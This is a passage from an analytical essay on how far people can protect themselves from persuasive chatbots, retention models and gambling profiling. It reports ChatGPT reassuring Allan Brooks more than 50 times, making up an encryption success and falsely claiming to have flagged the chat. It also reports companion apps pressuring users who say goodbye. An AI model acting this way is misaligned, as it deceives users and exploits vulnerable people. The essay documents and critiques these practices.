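Outside a trial, people choose whether to read a warning, take a course or install an adviser. They will do so only if they believe they need protection, and the people who believe this may not be the ones who need it most.

### Less biased than other people

The psychologists Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross introduced the term "bias blind spot" in 2002 for people's tendency to notice bias in others more readily than in themselves. People in their surveys rated themselves as less prone to common biases than the average American. In another study, Pronin and colleagues asked students to compare themselves with other students on good and bad traits, and most rated themselves favorably. The researchers then explained that people tend to overrate themselves in such comparisons. Most of the students who had rated themselves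 favorably still maintained that their ratings were accurate, or even too modest.

One explanation is that people look for bias in themselves by introspection but judge others by their behavior. Someone who wonders whether a chatbot has influenced her will mostly find her own reasons for continuing to use it, because she can detect little of the influence by introspection. She then can't correct her judgement, because she would first have to notice that something had distorted it.

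Media researchers describe a similar belief, the third-person effect, which the sociologist W. Phillips Davison named in 1983. People think persuasive messages influence others more than themselves. Sun, Pan and Shen pooled the evidence in 2008 and found an average gap of about 0.65 standard deviations. If estimates of a message's influence had a standard deviation of 20 points, people would rate its influence on others about 13 points higher than on themselves.

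This gap doesn't show which of the two estimates is wrong. Suppose a message moves everyone by 5 points. People who estimate 5 for themselves and 10 for others overestimate its effect on others, while people who estimate 0 for themselves and 5 for others underestimate its effect on themselves, but the gap is the same. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) describes the effect as an overestimate of other people's susceptibility, which would make it less worrying for self-protection than the bias blind spot.

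The same paper found the reverse pattern in eight language models. Asked whether a reply would change the mind of someone who had posted an opinion, the models predicted persuasion more often when playing that person than when playing an outside observer. Fan and colleagues similarly suggest that tests in which one AI tries to persuade another may overestimate how susceptible people are, at least to an agent that asks for money. An operator that simulates a user with a language model might therefore overestimate how easily she can be persuaded, while she underestimates it.

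### Showing people that an ad fooled them

People who think they are immune may see training as advice for somebody else. In *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002) tested a way around this. They taught students to ask whether the authority figure in an ad was a real expert on the product or someone who only looked like one, such as a model dressed as a stockbroker.

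In the first experiment, the training made ads with false authorities less persuasive and ads with real ones more persuasive. In the second experiment, students applied the lesson to ads they hadn't seen before. The effect lasted beyond the session and also appeared outside the laboratory.

The third experiment tested whether students also needed to see their own vulnerability. One group was only told during training that they were vulnerable. Another group first looked at an ad with a false authority and wrote down how convincing they found it. They were then told that if they had found the ad even somewhat convincing, it had fooled them. This second group resisted misleading ads the most, while the first did not clearly resist them better than students who received no training.

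The demonstration seems to have made the training work better, probably because it gave students evidence about themselves that they couldn't dismiss as applying only to other people. People often summarise the research as showing that training works only after such a demonstration, which goes a little too far, because the first two experiments found benefits without one.

The first experiment is also encouraging because students became more receptive to real experts as well as more resistant to false ones. The role-play tutorial for chatbot users did not clearly produce this discernment. But an ad with a false expert uses the same trick on every reader. A demonstration for a chatbot user would have to show her how her own weakness has affected her, for instance that she stayed up late on nine of the ten evenings when the chatbot asked about her sister. The operator is best placed to compile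 that record but has little reason to show it to her.

### Estimates of how far a chatbot has moved

Researchers could test self-knowledge directly by asking people how far an AI had changed their opinions and comparing their answers with the measured change. If a chatbot moved people an average of 9 points more than a neutral chat did, and their average estimate was 3 points, then as a group they would have missed two thirds of its influence. Researchers still couldn't tell which participants had misjudged themselves, because nobody knows what any one participant would have thought without the conversation.

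Evidence on how people judge their own susceptibility is scarce. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) examined a related question, whether people notice when a chatbot changes its opinion to suit them. Participants perceived that the gap between the chatbot's opinion and their own had narrowed, but by much less than it had. Those with a personalised chatbot perceived slightly more narrowing than those with a standard one, but participants could not tell which kind they had.

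Participants also rated how excessively the chatbot had agreed with them, on a scale where 5 was neutral and 9 was strongly sycophantic. Both averages were slightly below neutral, at 4.6 for the standard chatbot and 4.4 for the personalised one. The paper concludes that more than half of the participants reported sycophancy, but it counts everyone who gave a rating of 5 or more, including those who answered "neutral" and so hadn't reported sycophancy.

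Even a person who knows her own mind well can misjudge things if she doesn't notice this drift. If she thinks the chatbot reached its opinion independently, its agreement will seem like support from a second source, even though it partly repeats what she told it.

### Fifty requests for a reality check

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter who lived near Toronto, came to believe he had discovered a mathematical formula that could break the encryption protecting the internet. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reconstructs the episode from his full conversation history with ChatGPT. He spent 300 hours talking with the chatbot over 21 days. He wrote 90,000 words, and it wrote more than a million.

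Brooks was suspicious from the start. Eight hours after his first question, which was about pi, he asked ChatGPT whether he sounded delusional. It replied that he was "not even remotely crazy." Brooks had not finished high school, and ChatGPT listed people without degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci. Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times in all, and ChatGPT reassured him each time.

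He tried other checks too, but the chatbot influenced most of them. When he wanted proof, it claimed to have cracked a standard form of encryption in a simulation. It had first written real programs, but when these made little progress, it made up a success, and he lacked the expertise to tell that it was fake. When the security professionals he wrote to didn't answer, the chatbot told him they were silent because his findings were so serious. His best friend saw excerpts from the conversation and also believed in the discovery.

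Repeated reassurance from one source can do a lot of harm if a person treats each answer as new evidence. Suppose someone thinks his formula has a one in a thousand chance of being right, and treats each reassurance from a chatbot as an independent opinion from an adviser who is right 80% of the time. Each reassurance multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so five of them raise the chance to about 50%. But if the chatbot would reassure him whether or not the formula was right, its reassurance isn't evidence, and the chance is still one in a thousand after fifty answers.

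The experts' continued silence eventually made Brooks doubt the discovery again. He asked ChatGPT once more whether it had all been a hallucination, and it insisted that the work was sound. He then described the discovery to Google's Gemini, a chatbot he used at work. Gemini put the chance that it was true close to 0%. He confronted ChatGPT with this answer, and after a long exchange it admitted that the discovery was false.

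Gemini's advantage was that it received the whole story at once, in Brooks's summary, instead of taking part as it developed. When the reporters gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 short excerpts from the conversation and had them write the next reply, both encouraged Brooks much as ChatGPT had, so Gemini was not simply more honest. Opening a new chat with the same product may not give a user this advantage. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, pointed out that ChatGPT's memory feature can bring earlier conversations into a new one.

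Newer models may be safer, but not uniformly. In April 2026, 404 Media reported that researchers in New York and London had tested five models by posing as a user with delusional beliefs. Some models encouraged the delusions more than others, so a second chatbot is a useful check only if the user happens to pick one that is less likely to encourage them.

Brooks also had no reliable way to get help through the chatbot. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the transcript and found that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely claimed to have flagged the conversation to the company.

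The case is weaker evidence about systems that model individuals. ChatGPT based its replies on what Brooks had written and produced a story that suited an ambitious man who had lost his business in a divorce. Nothing in the reporting shows that it predicted his reactions or that anyone designed it to exploit his ambitions.

### People who knew how chatbots work

Brooks knew little about language models, but technical knowledge has not always protected people. In 2023, a software engineer who had studied AI safety for several years wrote a first-person account of falling in love with a chatbot character. He had dismissed language models as autocomplete and thought people who saw a mind in them were gullible. He had set up the character himself with a one-sentence description and expected it to bore him.

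He never forgot that he was talking to a program, but he decided this didn't matter, reasoning that a human personality is also a kind of story, one that runs on a brain. When a reply made no sense, he blamed the technology and regenerated it until he got a good one, so he was selecting the evidence that impressed him. Eventually the character asked whether it was ethical to keep it imprisoned for his entertainment. He planned to train a new model on their conversations so that it would remember him. A friend later pointed out that this would have taught the model his psychological weaknesses.

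The attachment broke by accident. He restarted the conversation and asked the character how it felt, and it replied that it had discovered a potent way to manipulate human minds. When he asked what the manipulation was for, it announced a plan for AI supremacy. He recognised this as a science fiction cliché, but it spoiled the romance. The announcement was no better evidence of the chatbot's aims than its affection had been. He stopped talking to the character, then went back when a reader asked to see an example. He had been depressed at the time and had recently left a relationship, but he warned readers not to make too much of that, because it would let them assume they were safe.

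A third case involves a woman who had worked on large language models. López González reports in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* that the woman hoped a chatbot could digitally resurrect her brother, who had died three years earlier. According to UCSF (2026), the University of California hospital and medical school whose psychiatrists studied her chat logs, ChatGPT warned her that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life", and reassured her that she wasn't crazy. The partial warning may have made the rest more believable.

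She had no history of psychosis, but she had slept badly, took prescribed stimulants and was prone to magical thinking. Any of these might have made her ill without a chatbot, or made her more likely to seek this kind of conversation. Her chat logs can't show what would have happened if the chatbot had written something else.

Experts disagree about Brooks too. A Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of Brooks's chat saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, and thought his cannabis use was significant. Brooks's therapist did not think he had been psychotic, and Brooks said he had smoked for decades without such problems.

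Other accounts suggest that recovery can depend on medical care rather than insight. *Surviving AI Psychosis*, an essay in Reboot, describes its writer's delusions about AI alignment and recovery in hospital with sleep and medication. It also describes a common progression in which people first come to trust a chatbot because it is useful for ordinary things. This fits Brooks, who had asked ChatGPT for recipes and advice for years before it told him he was a genius.

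### How common such cases are

Writers often call these episodes "AI psychosis", which is not a formal diagnosis. Zafar's *AI Psychosis* describes it as a state in which users forget they are talking to software. That description doesn't fit Brooks or the engineer, who both knew throughout that they were talking to software.

News outlets have reported dozens of cases, according to Columbia Magazine. Zafar also reports that Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, had seen a dozen patients hospitalized with psychosis linked to AI use. Sakata did not think AI was directly responsible, but believed it had played a key part in the feedback that distorted their thinking. We can't calculate a rate from a count of hospital patients, because it leaves out people who used chatbots in the same way and stayed well.

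In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Santa Clara University puts the number of weekly users at 800 million, so these percentages would represent about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

These estimates don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Some users would have had psychosis or mania that week anyway, and a user attached to ChatGPT might be content. The company also chose what to count as a sign and how to detect it. Small detection errors matter a great deal when behaviour is this rare. A detector that wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000 would by itself produce a rate of 0.05%. According to Santa Clara University, Adler has cautioned that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects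 well on them.

These figures exclude people who became suspicious and left. The New York Times found Brooks because he had posted about his experience on Reddit. Someone who asks a chatbot one sceptical question, dislikes the answer and closes the app has nothing to post about and no reason to see a psychiatrist. If 10,000 people had doubts like his and 9,990 of them left within an hour, reporters would still hear mainly from the other ten. To estimate how often suspicion protects people, researchers would have to survey a random sample of current and former users and compare their answers with their chat logs.

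## Deployed systems that predict and delay leaving

People who become suspicious of an app and leave seldom appear in news reports, but the operator has a record of each of them. It can use those records to predict who will leave next, though this requires months of data on many users. To react when a user says goodbye, it needs only the message she has just typed. It can also use her weaknesses to keep her, which requires knowledge of her in particular, but there is much less evidence that commercial products do this.

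### How a churn model works

Businesses call the loss of customers churn, and a churn model predicts which users are about to leave. To build one, an operator might take its records for January to March and mark everyone who left in April. It then trains a model to find what those users did beforehand, such as logging in less often, complaining, or looking up how to cancel. The model gives each current user a score, her estimated probability of leaving in the next month. The operator sends a reminder or an offer to everyone whose score is above some threshold.

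Suppose an app has 100,000 users and 5,000 of them will leave next month. The model flags 60% of the leavers and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else.

| | Will leave | Will stay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3,000 | 9,500 | 12,500 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 | 85,500 | 87,500 |
| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

Only 24% of the users flagged by the model are real leavers. The group of users who stay is so large that wrongly flagging even a small percentage of them produces more false flags than correct ones.

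So weak a model can still be profitable. Suppose a reminder costs 10 cents to send and persuades 5% of real leavers to stay, and each of them is worth $20 to the operator. Contacting the 12,500 flagged users costs $1,250 and keeps 150 people worth $3,000, a profit of $1,750. Contacting all 100,000 users would keep 250 people worth $5,000 but would cost $10,000. More generally, if a message costs c, works on a share s of leavers and keeps users worth v each, the average profit per flagged user is:

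0.24 × s × v − c

With these figures, the operator makes money as long as a message costs less than 24 cents.

The operator needs a more accurate model if its offer is expensive. If it gave every flagged user $5, it would spend $62,500, including $47,500 on people who were staying anyway. Even if the money persuaded 30% of the flagged users who would have left to stay, keeping them would be worth only $18,000.

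A chatbot's message costs almost nothing to send, so its operator could skip the model and send the message to everyone. The main drawback is that the message annoys some people. In the example, the operator ends up with fewer users if the reminder drives away more than 150 (about 1.6%) of the 9,500 people who were going to stay.

### Contact that makes people leave

Contacting customers can cause more of them to leave than it retains. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations*, by Eva Ascarza and colleagues, reports a large field experiment at a mobile phone company. The company encouraged some customers to switch to the plan that would cost them least and left others alone. Over the next three months, 10% of the customers who received a recommendation left, compared with 6% of the others. If contact had the same effect on the 12,500 flagged users in the example,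 the operator would lose an extra 500.

The experiment's pricing plan recommendations drove customers away, even though the advice was apparently good for them. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Retention Plans Don't Work*, co-author Iyengar warns companies not to remind customers that they have options. A customer who hasn't thought about her phone plan for a year may start comparing companies once somebody mentions it. The experiment doesn't show that every attempt to keep someone who is likely to leave will backfire. For example, a companion app that asks a user about her sister doesn't prompt the user to compare it with other apps.

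Ascarza (2018) later argued in *Retention Futility* that the usual practice of contacting the customers most likely to leave may be ineffective. According to the American Marketing Association's *Ascarza's Retention Futility* (2019), she proposes choosing customers by "lift", meaning how favourably they will respond to the attempt to keep them, and supports this with field data from a wireless company. Aurélie Lemmens similarly objects, in an article from the Erasmus Centre for Data Analytics, that some customers are likely to leave whatever the company does and that some are worth more to it than others.

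A model that predicts whose behaviour an intervention will change is called an uplift model. To train one, the operator contacts users at random, fits one model to the people it contacted and another to the rest, and subtracts one prediction from the other. Here are three invented users:

| User | Chance of leaving without a message | Chance of leaving after a message | Effect of the message |
|---|---|---|---|
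| Anna | 90% | 89% | −1 point |
| Beth | 40% | 55% | +15 points |
| Carla | 30% | 15% | −15 points |

A churn model would rank Anna first and Carla last. An operator using an uplift model would contact Carla, leave Beth alone, and contact Anna only if a message is very cheap. An uplift model needs more data than a churn model because it takes the difference between two predictions, and an error in either one carries over into that difference.

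Resisting messages gives people some protection from operators that use uplift models. If Beth reliably deletes apps that send her pleading messages, the operator has a commercial reason to stop sending them, even if it doesn't know why she deletes the apps. But the operator can also test several messages to find one that works on her. Carla, by contrast, receives more messages because they work on her. An operator that uses uplift models well will therefore put the most pressure on the people least able to resist it.

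### Detecting a goodbye

Some users say goodbye before they leave a companion app, so the app can detect that they are about to go without a churn model. De Freitas and colleagues searched three sets of conversations for 60 common farewell expressions, such as "goodbye" and "ttyl" (talk to you later). They found at least one in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, in 11.5% of 20,810 with Flourish, a companion app designed for well-being, and in 11.8% of 2,198 from an earlier study where people chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes a day.

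Longer conversations were more likely to include a farewell, and more than half of the longest ones did. So the people most involved with a chatbot are the most likely to tell it when they are leaving. Users can withhold this signal by closing the app without saying goodbye, as people seem to have done in most of these conversations.

De Freitas and colleagues then audited six popular companion apps to see how they responded. GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with the app's chatbot, then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers did this 200 times for each app, and two of them sorted the replies by hand. They identified six emotional tactics:

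- suggesting that the user is leaving too soon
- hinting at something she will miss
- implying that her departure will hurt the chatbot
- pressing her to answer a question
- ignoring the farewell
- acting as if she needs permission to go, for example by describing the character grabbing her arm

At least one of these tactics appeared in 59% of PolyBuzz's replies, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's and 13.5% of Chai's. Flourish used none. The paper's headline average of 37.4% excludes Flourish. The average across all 1,200 farewells, including Flourish's, is about 31%.

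The audit tested real products, but real users might get different replies. Four exchanges is early to leave a conversation, which could explain why the most common tactic was to complain that the user was leaving too soon. On some of the apps, users create the characters, so a possessive reply might come from a character whose creator wanted it to be possessive. The audit doesn't show whether a company wrote the tactics into the model's instructions, training on engagement produced them, or the model was imitating romantic fiction.

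The researchers opened a new account or conversation each time so that the app could not use earlier chats. The apps therefore produced these replies with almost no information about the user. The replies are strong evidence that deployed companion apps respond to a goodbye with emotional pressure, but they are no evidence that the apps tailor that pressure to the individual. The researchers could have tested for tailoring by giving one account the history of a lonely user and another the history of a contented user, then comparing the replies to the same goodbye.

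### How long the replies delayed people

To measure the effect of such replies, De Freitas and colleagues built their own companion chatbot, Jessie. After 15 minutes of conversation, 1,161 American adults had to choose and send a farewell. Jessie answered with either a friendly goodbye or one of five replies that used a tactic from the audit. People could then end the conversation or continue for up to ten minutes.

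In a separate experiment, 1,137 people only read a short exchange with an imaginary app and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using it. The table combines the two experiments.

| Reply to the farewell | Average time afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit (other participants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43.0 |
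| Grabbing the user by the arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70.0 |

All five replies significantly increased how long people stayed and how many messages they sent. The paper's figure of up to 14 times more engagement refers to messages sent after the hint about one more thing. The ratio is large because people who received a neutral goodbye hardly wrote anything. The hint added about three messages and 82 seconds, far less than the twenty minutes in the example of the user whose chatbot asks about her sister.

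The neutral reply also closed the conversation, while most of the others gave people something to answer. Some of the delay may have come from continuing the conversation rather than from manipulation. A friendly question about the user's plans for tomorrow would have been a useful comparison. Participants also said goodbye because the researchers told them to, not because they had decided to leave. Someone who needs to sleep might be harder to delay, although a user who depends on her companion might be easier.

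After the conversation, people rated how curious, angry and guilty they had felt when they read the reply, and how much they had wanted to continue for pleasure. Curiosity statistically explained part of the effect of the hint. Anger explained part of the increase in messages and words for all five tactics, but not the increase in time, which suggests that angry people wrote back quickly and left. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effects, so people did not seem to stay because they were enjoying themselves. People gave these ratings after they had decided how long to stay, so the ratings are weaker evidence about causes than the differences in the table.

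The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had sent at least one more message after a manipulative reply. About 75% of these people repeated that they were leaving. Around 43% were polite about it, 31% showed curiosity and 15% objected, with some people counted more than once. One participant offered to come back after eight that evening, although Jessie's last message had described grabbing them by the arm. The ferry passengers who took a bad lottery did so to avoid offending a human interviewer, but some of Jessie's users were similarly polite to software they had used for 15 minutes.

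A further experiment with 1,160 people tested whether the hint works without an established relationship. The hint delayed people's leaving about equally after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. It raised their curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 but did not detectably change how much they expected to enjoy continuing. Both conversations were too short to resemble months with a companion, so the experiment provides little evidence about guilt or attachment.

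### Whether recognising the tactic helped

The experiments can't show whether people who recognised the manipulation stayed for less time or more, because the researchers measured time only for people who talked to Jessie and collected ratings of manipulation only from people who read the imaginary exchange. Comparing the two groups can still show which replies people consider manipulative.

Readers rated all five replies as more manipulative than a neutral one. Three raised readers' intention to quit by 15 to 28 points. The other two, the hint about one more thing and the complaint about leaving early, did not raise it significantly. Readers noticed these two tactics to some extent but were apparently not bothered enough to want to leave, whereas De Freitas and colleagues suggest that subtle tactics may escape notice.

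Intentions may also predict quitting poorly. The readers had no history with the app, and even those who saw the neutral reply gave an average rating of 45.6. People with a year of conversations to lose might feel just as angry and still keep the app. If the ratings do predict behaviour, an operator that tested all five replies would drop the crudest ones because they angered users, and keep the hint, which delayed people the longest without making them more likely to quit.

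### What a betting firm knew about its customers

Gambling is the best-documented case of a business modelling vulnerable customers, largely because some of them used data protection law to obtain their records. One had stopped gambling when Sky Bet, a British betting app, marked him as a customer to "win back". Records he shared with The New York Times, whose article Jordan News reprinted as *What a gambling app knows about you*, show that a model estimated he would be worth about $1,500 if he started again. He received an email about a chance to win more than $40,000 on slot machines after the software flagged that he was likely to open it.

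Those records include predictions of what he was worth and what he would open. They also show why a model built to keep customers from leaving is dangerous for someone trying to quit. In its data, a gambler who has lost interest looks much like one who is struggling to stop, and the operator loses the same revenue from both.

The fullest account of such profiling comes from a lawsuit by an anonymous former customer, known as RTM, against the company that trades as Sky Betting and Gaming. The Guardian's *UK betting giants under fire for ads targeting at-risk gamblers* (2025) reports that he lost £46,000 and that the data about him filled more than 2,400 spreadsheets. The company labelled him a "high-value" customer. Its measures to stop marketing to people at high risk did not take effect, even though he was spending all his wages.

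In January 2025, the High Court ruled that the company had acted unlawfully, because RTM's gambling problem had impaired his ability to consent to its marketing and its use of his data. The Court of Appeal set that decision aside in April 2026, in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor*. It held that consent depends on what a customer does, such as ticking a box, and on whether the request was fair and clear. A company doesn't have to prove what was in the customer's mind, and the customer's vulnerability is irrelevant to whether they consented. The case has to go back to the High Court, where RTM still has a claim that the company used his data unfairly.

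The judgment also describes how little the available choices protected him. A gambler faced with a consent form has to protect himself while he is trying to place a bet. The company's records show that he ticked every box when it renewed its privacy terms in 2018. He said that if he did, it was to make the material go away. The trial judge found that he wanted the marketing and perhaps even craved it.

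Refusing cookies would not have helped much either. The company gave evidence, which the Court of Appeal accepted, that it built its profiles mainly from customers' transactions and did not use cookies for the emails RTM complained about. A customer who blocks tracking by other websites still gives the bookmaker transaction data whenever he places a bet.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, reprimanded Sky Betting and Gaming because, in early 2023, it shared visitors' data with advertising firms before the visitors could accept or reject cookies. The ICO had also investigated whether the company was deliberately misusing data to target vulnerable gamblers, but *Action taken against Sky Betting and Gaming for using cookies without consent* (2024) states that the regulator found no evidence of this. The company's owner told The Guardian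 that it had made significant changes since RTM was a customer.

### One score, used for protection or marketing

A gambler who bets more often, stakes more and tries to win back his losses is both a valuable customer and a person at risk, so the same records can be used to label him as either. The company that had called RTM high-value eventually suspended his account for safer-gambling reasons, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1428*. The New Statesman argues that gambling operators could use their data to detect addiction as it emerges, but have a strong financial incentive to market to the people most at risk.

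Researchers have also trained models to predict which gamblers will self-exclude, or ask an operator to bar them from betting. The method is the same as for churn, with past self-excluders in place of past leavers. Self-exclusion is an imperfect label for problem gambling, because many people with a gambling problem never self-exclude, and the training data counts them as customers without one.

The operator decides how to treat someone with a high score. It could stop sending her promotions and have a trained member of staff call her, or it could offer her a free bet before she excludes herself. A model that is correct for 24% of the people it flags is too weak to justify closing their accounts, but good enough for a smaller step such as pausing promotions or sending a bonus. Pausing promotions costs the operator revenue from everyone flagged, including the 76% who were not going to exclude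 themselves, whereas a bonus may bring revenue in. Unless a rule requires the pause, the operator has more incentive to send the bonus.

Customers may receive promotions even after asking to be excluded. The Guardian reports that Britain's Gambling Commission fined Paddy Power, another bookmaker, £490,000 in 2023 for sending a promotional notification to people who had signed up to exclude themselves. These people had told Paddy Power what they wanted, so it didn't need to predict anything about them.

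### Whether anyone exploited a personal weakness

The Sky Bet records show that a deployed system made predictions about individuals and used them in marketing to people with a gambling problem. Evidence that the system exploited a weakness would also have to show that the weakness affected whom it contacted, when, or with what message. Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling* reports that, according to RTM's lawyer, the company recorded details such as a customer's favourite time of day for gambling. That would be useful for timing an email, but the Court of Appeal noted that the trial judge had not found that the company had grounds to know RTM was a problem gambler.

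A sales pitch provides more direct evidence of intent. PoliticsHome's *How big data is being cynically exploited by the gambling industry* quotes an employee of Optimove, a firm that helps gambling companies keep customers. He told an industry conference that when a big loser's balance reaches zero, the firm can target him at that moment with some kind of cashback. This would exploit a temporary state, and it needs only a record of the balance, not a model of personality. But the source is an opinion piece by a campaign group opposed to the industry, and the employee was describing what his firm could do, not measured results.

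It is also hard to tell how much the marketing changed anyone's behaviour. The Guardian reports that RTM received at least 1,389 emails in 2017 and 2018, and that he often deposited money as a direct result. The marketing began in late July 2017, so he received two to three emails a day on average, and almost any deposit would have come within hours of one. A heavy gambler would have made some of those deposits anyway. If the company had withheld its emails from a random group of customers, as operators do to train uplift models, it could calculate how much extra the others deposited because of them. RTM could not calculate the emails' effect on him from the 2,400 spreadsheets he had about himself.

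## Field evidence on hiding data, binding oneself in advance and legal limits

RTM had to decide whether to consent to marketing while he was trying to place a bet, which is a bad time to make that decision. People can also protect themselves earlier, by keeping data from a system or limiting their own later behaviour. A law can restrict the system even if they do neither.

### Behaving differently because an algorithm is learning

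Many people already edit the record a recommendation system keeps of them. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this on 750 people using a custom music player. In the first session, participants listened as they would on an ordinary streaming service. Before the second, each read one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned people's tastes. Half the participants also expected personal recommendations at the end.

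People who read that the algorithm mainly tracked likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as often as people who read that it mainly tracked how long they listened. The researchers controlled which songs people heard, so the difference came from what people believed about the algorithm. People who expected recommendations also behaved differently from the rest on almost every measure, which suggests they weren't just trying to please the researchers.

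Cen and colleagues describe a naive user as someone who responds to each song in whatever way she enjoys most at the time. A strategic user also considers how her response will affect later recommendations. Suppose a song is worth 5 to her, but playing it will fill the next ten recommendations with songs worth 2 each instead of 3. Playing it gives her 5 + 20 = 25 in total, while skipping it gives her 30, so a strategic user skips a song she likes. If she is wrong about the algorithm and playing the song would not have changed her recommendations, she loses 5 by skipping it and gains nothing later.

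Nearly half of the participants said they did similar things on real platforms. Some ignored content they liked to avoid getting too much more of it, and others used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods. Most such behaviour is meant to get better recommendations, though, and the experiment measured how people behaved, not how well an algorithm could predict them afterwards, so it is an assumption that this behaviour protects anyone from steering.

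People also adapted to a description of the algorithm, and on a real platform the operator writes that description. An operator could announce that it learns from likes without disclosing that it also records how long people watch. Users would then be careful about what they like but not about how long they watch.

### How much a system can still infer

Blocking trackers doesn't hide what people do inside an operator's own app, as RTM's case showed, and hiding one fact may leave others that point to the same conclusion. Suppose that 20% of an app's users are lonely, and that late-night use and long messages are each three times as common among lonely users as among the rest. If the two signs are otherwise unrelated, the odds that a user who shows both is lonely are 0.25 × 3 × 3 = 2.25, which is a 69% chance. If she hides one sign, the chance is still 43%, and she has to hide both to bring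 it back to 20%. The operator learned from other users what these signs mean, so she can't remove that knowledge by withholding her own data.

She could give the system false data instead, but random noise mostly just slows its learning. Suppose she stays after 80% of replies about her family and 30% of replies about work. To hide this, she flips a coin on half of her evenings to decide whether to stay. The system now records that she stays after 65% of the family replies and 40% of the work replies. The gap has shrunk from 50 points to 25, so the system needs about five times as many evenings of data to detect it with the same confidence. A companion app that she uses every night will collect that much data within months.

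A consistent lie is harder for the system to average out. If she always leaves when the chatbot mentions her sister, the system will learn that the subject doesn't work on her. But she would have to resist every time, and if she could do that, she wouldn't need to deceive the system. False answers are easier to keep up for facts she types in once, such as her age. They can weaken tailored messages, as Hackenburg and Margetts found, but a chatbot gains so little from correct personal details that falsifying them may not help her much.

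All of this takes effort from the user and makes the system less useful. A companion app that remembers nothing about a user's sister is less able to exploit the user's affection for her, but it's also a less satisfying companion.

### Foreseeing one's own lapses

At noon, someone may sincerely plan to log off at eleven, and at eleven she may stay anyway. Economists explain this with present bias, a tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens immediately. Suppose staying gives her 50 in pleasure that night and costs her 80 in tiredness the next day. At noon, both are in the future, and she plans to leave. At eleven, the pleasure is immediate, and she multiplies the later cost by a factor β. If β is 0.5, staying is worth

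50 − 0.5 × 80 = 10

so she stays. A commitment device could make her leave if it charged her more than 10 on the spot.

Whether she chooses a large enough penalty depends on what she believes about β:

- If she knows that it is 0.5, she sets a penalty of 11 and leaves on time.
- If she thinks it is 1, she expects to leave without any help. She never sets a penalty, so she stays but pays nothing.
- If she thinks it is 0.6, she expects staying to be worth only 50 − 48 = 2 and sets a penalty of 5, which looks ample. At eleven she stays and pays the 5.

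The woman who half understands her weakness ends up worse off than the one who doesn't understand it at all. Even with a belief of 0.51, she sets too small a penalty if she picks the smallest one she expects to work, because that is just over 9.2 and she needs more than 10. She could protect herself by adding a safety margin, but a large penalty is risky if she might one night have a good reason to stay.

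*When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) found this pattern in a field experiment with a bank in the Philippines. The 913 participants, who lived in low-income areas, each received a personal savings plan for an expense such as school fees and a free account containing 100 pesos. Half of them could also make their plan binding by opening an account that required regular deposits and charged a penalty if they stopped. They chose the penalty themselves, and the money went to charity.

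Only 27% of the people who received this offer accepted it, but it raised average bank savings across everyone who received it by 429 pesos by the goal date each person had set. People who received no offer of a binding account saved 27 pesos on average. But 55% of those who accepted broke their contract and lost between 150 and 300 pesos, about a day's wage. More than half of them did so immediately after opening the account, so few of those who broke their contract had gained any savings from it.

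The average combines two opposite results. Of everyone who received the offer, about 12% signed up and completed their plan, while about 15% signed up and paid a penalty.

Bad luck could explain some of the failures, but John points out that random setbacks would have interrupted plans at every stage, and most clients either stopped at once or finished the whole plan. People who seemed more aware of their own present bias were less likely to sign up. Among those who did sign up, the more aware ones chose higher penalties and failed less often. This fits the theory, but awareness is hard to measure. John estimated it by combining people's inconsistent choices about time with the temptation they reported.

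High failure rates are common in the other trials that John reviews:

| Commitment | Share who kept it | What the others lost |
|---|---|---|
| Regular savings deposits (John) | 45% | 150–300 pesos |
| Bet on losing weight | 20% | Stakes averaging $143 |
| Savings forfeited after a failed nicotine test | 34% | An average of 277 pesos |
| Pledge not to miss the gym for 14 days | 63% | Stakes averaging $58 |

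People who break a contract may still have gained something from trying. Offering smokers a contract to quit raised the share who quit by 3 percentage points, even though two thirds of those who signed one failed the test.

A company can also profit when customers misjudge themselves. John cites research on American gym members, fewer than a quarter of whom went often enough to justify a flat fee. An operator with a model of each customer could exploit such mistakes more deliberately. It might know a customer's present bias (β) better than she does and offer her a commitment slightly too weak to make her follow through.

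### Limits on phone use

Blocking an app removes the option to use it, so there is no need to choose a penalty for using it. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) tested daily app limits in an experiment with about 2,000 American adults who had installed an app that recorded their phone use. A randomly chosen group could set a limit for each app on their phones. New limits took effect the next day, and most people could not override them immediately.

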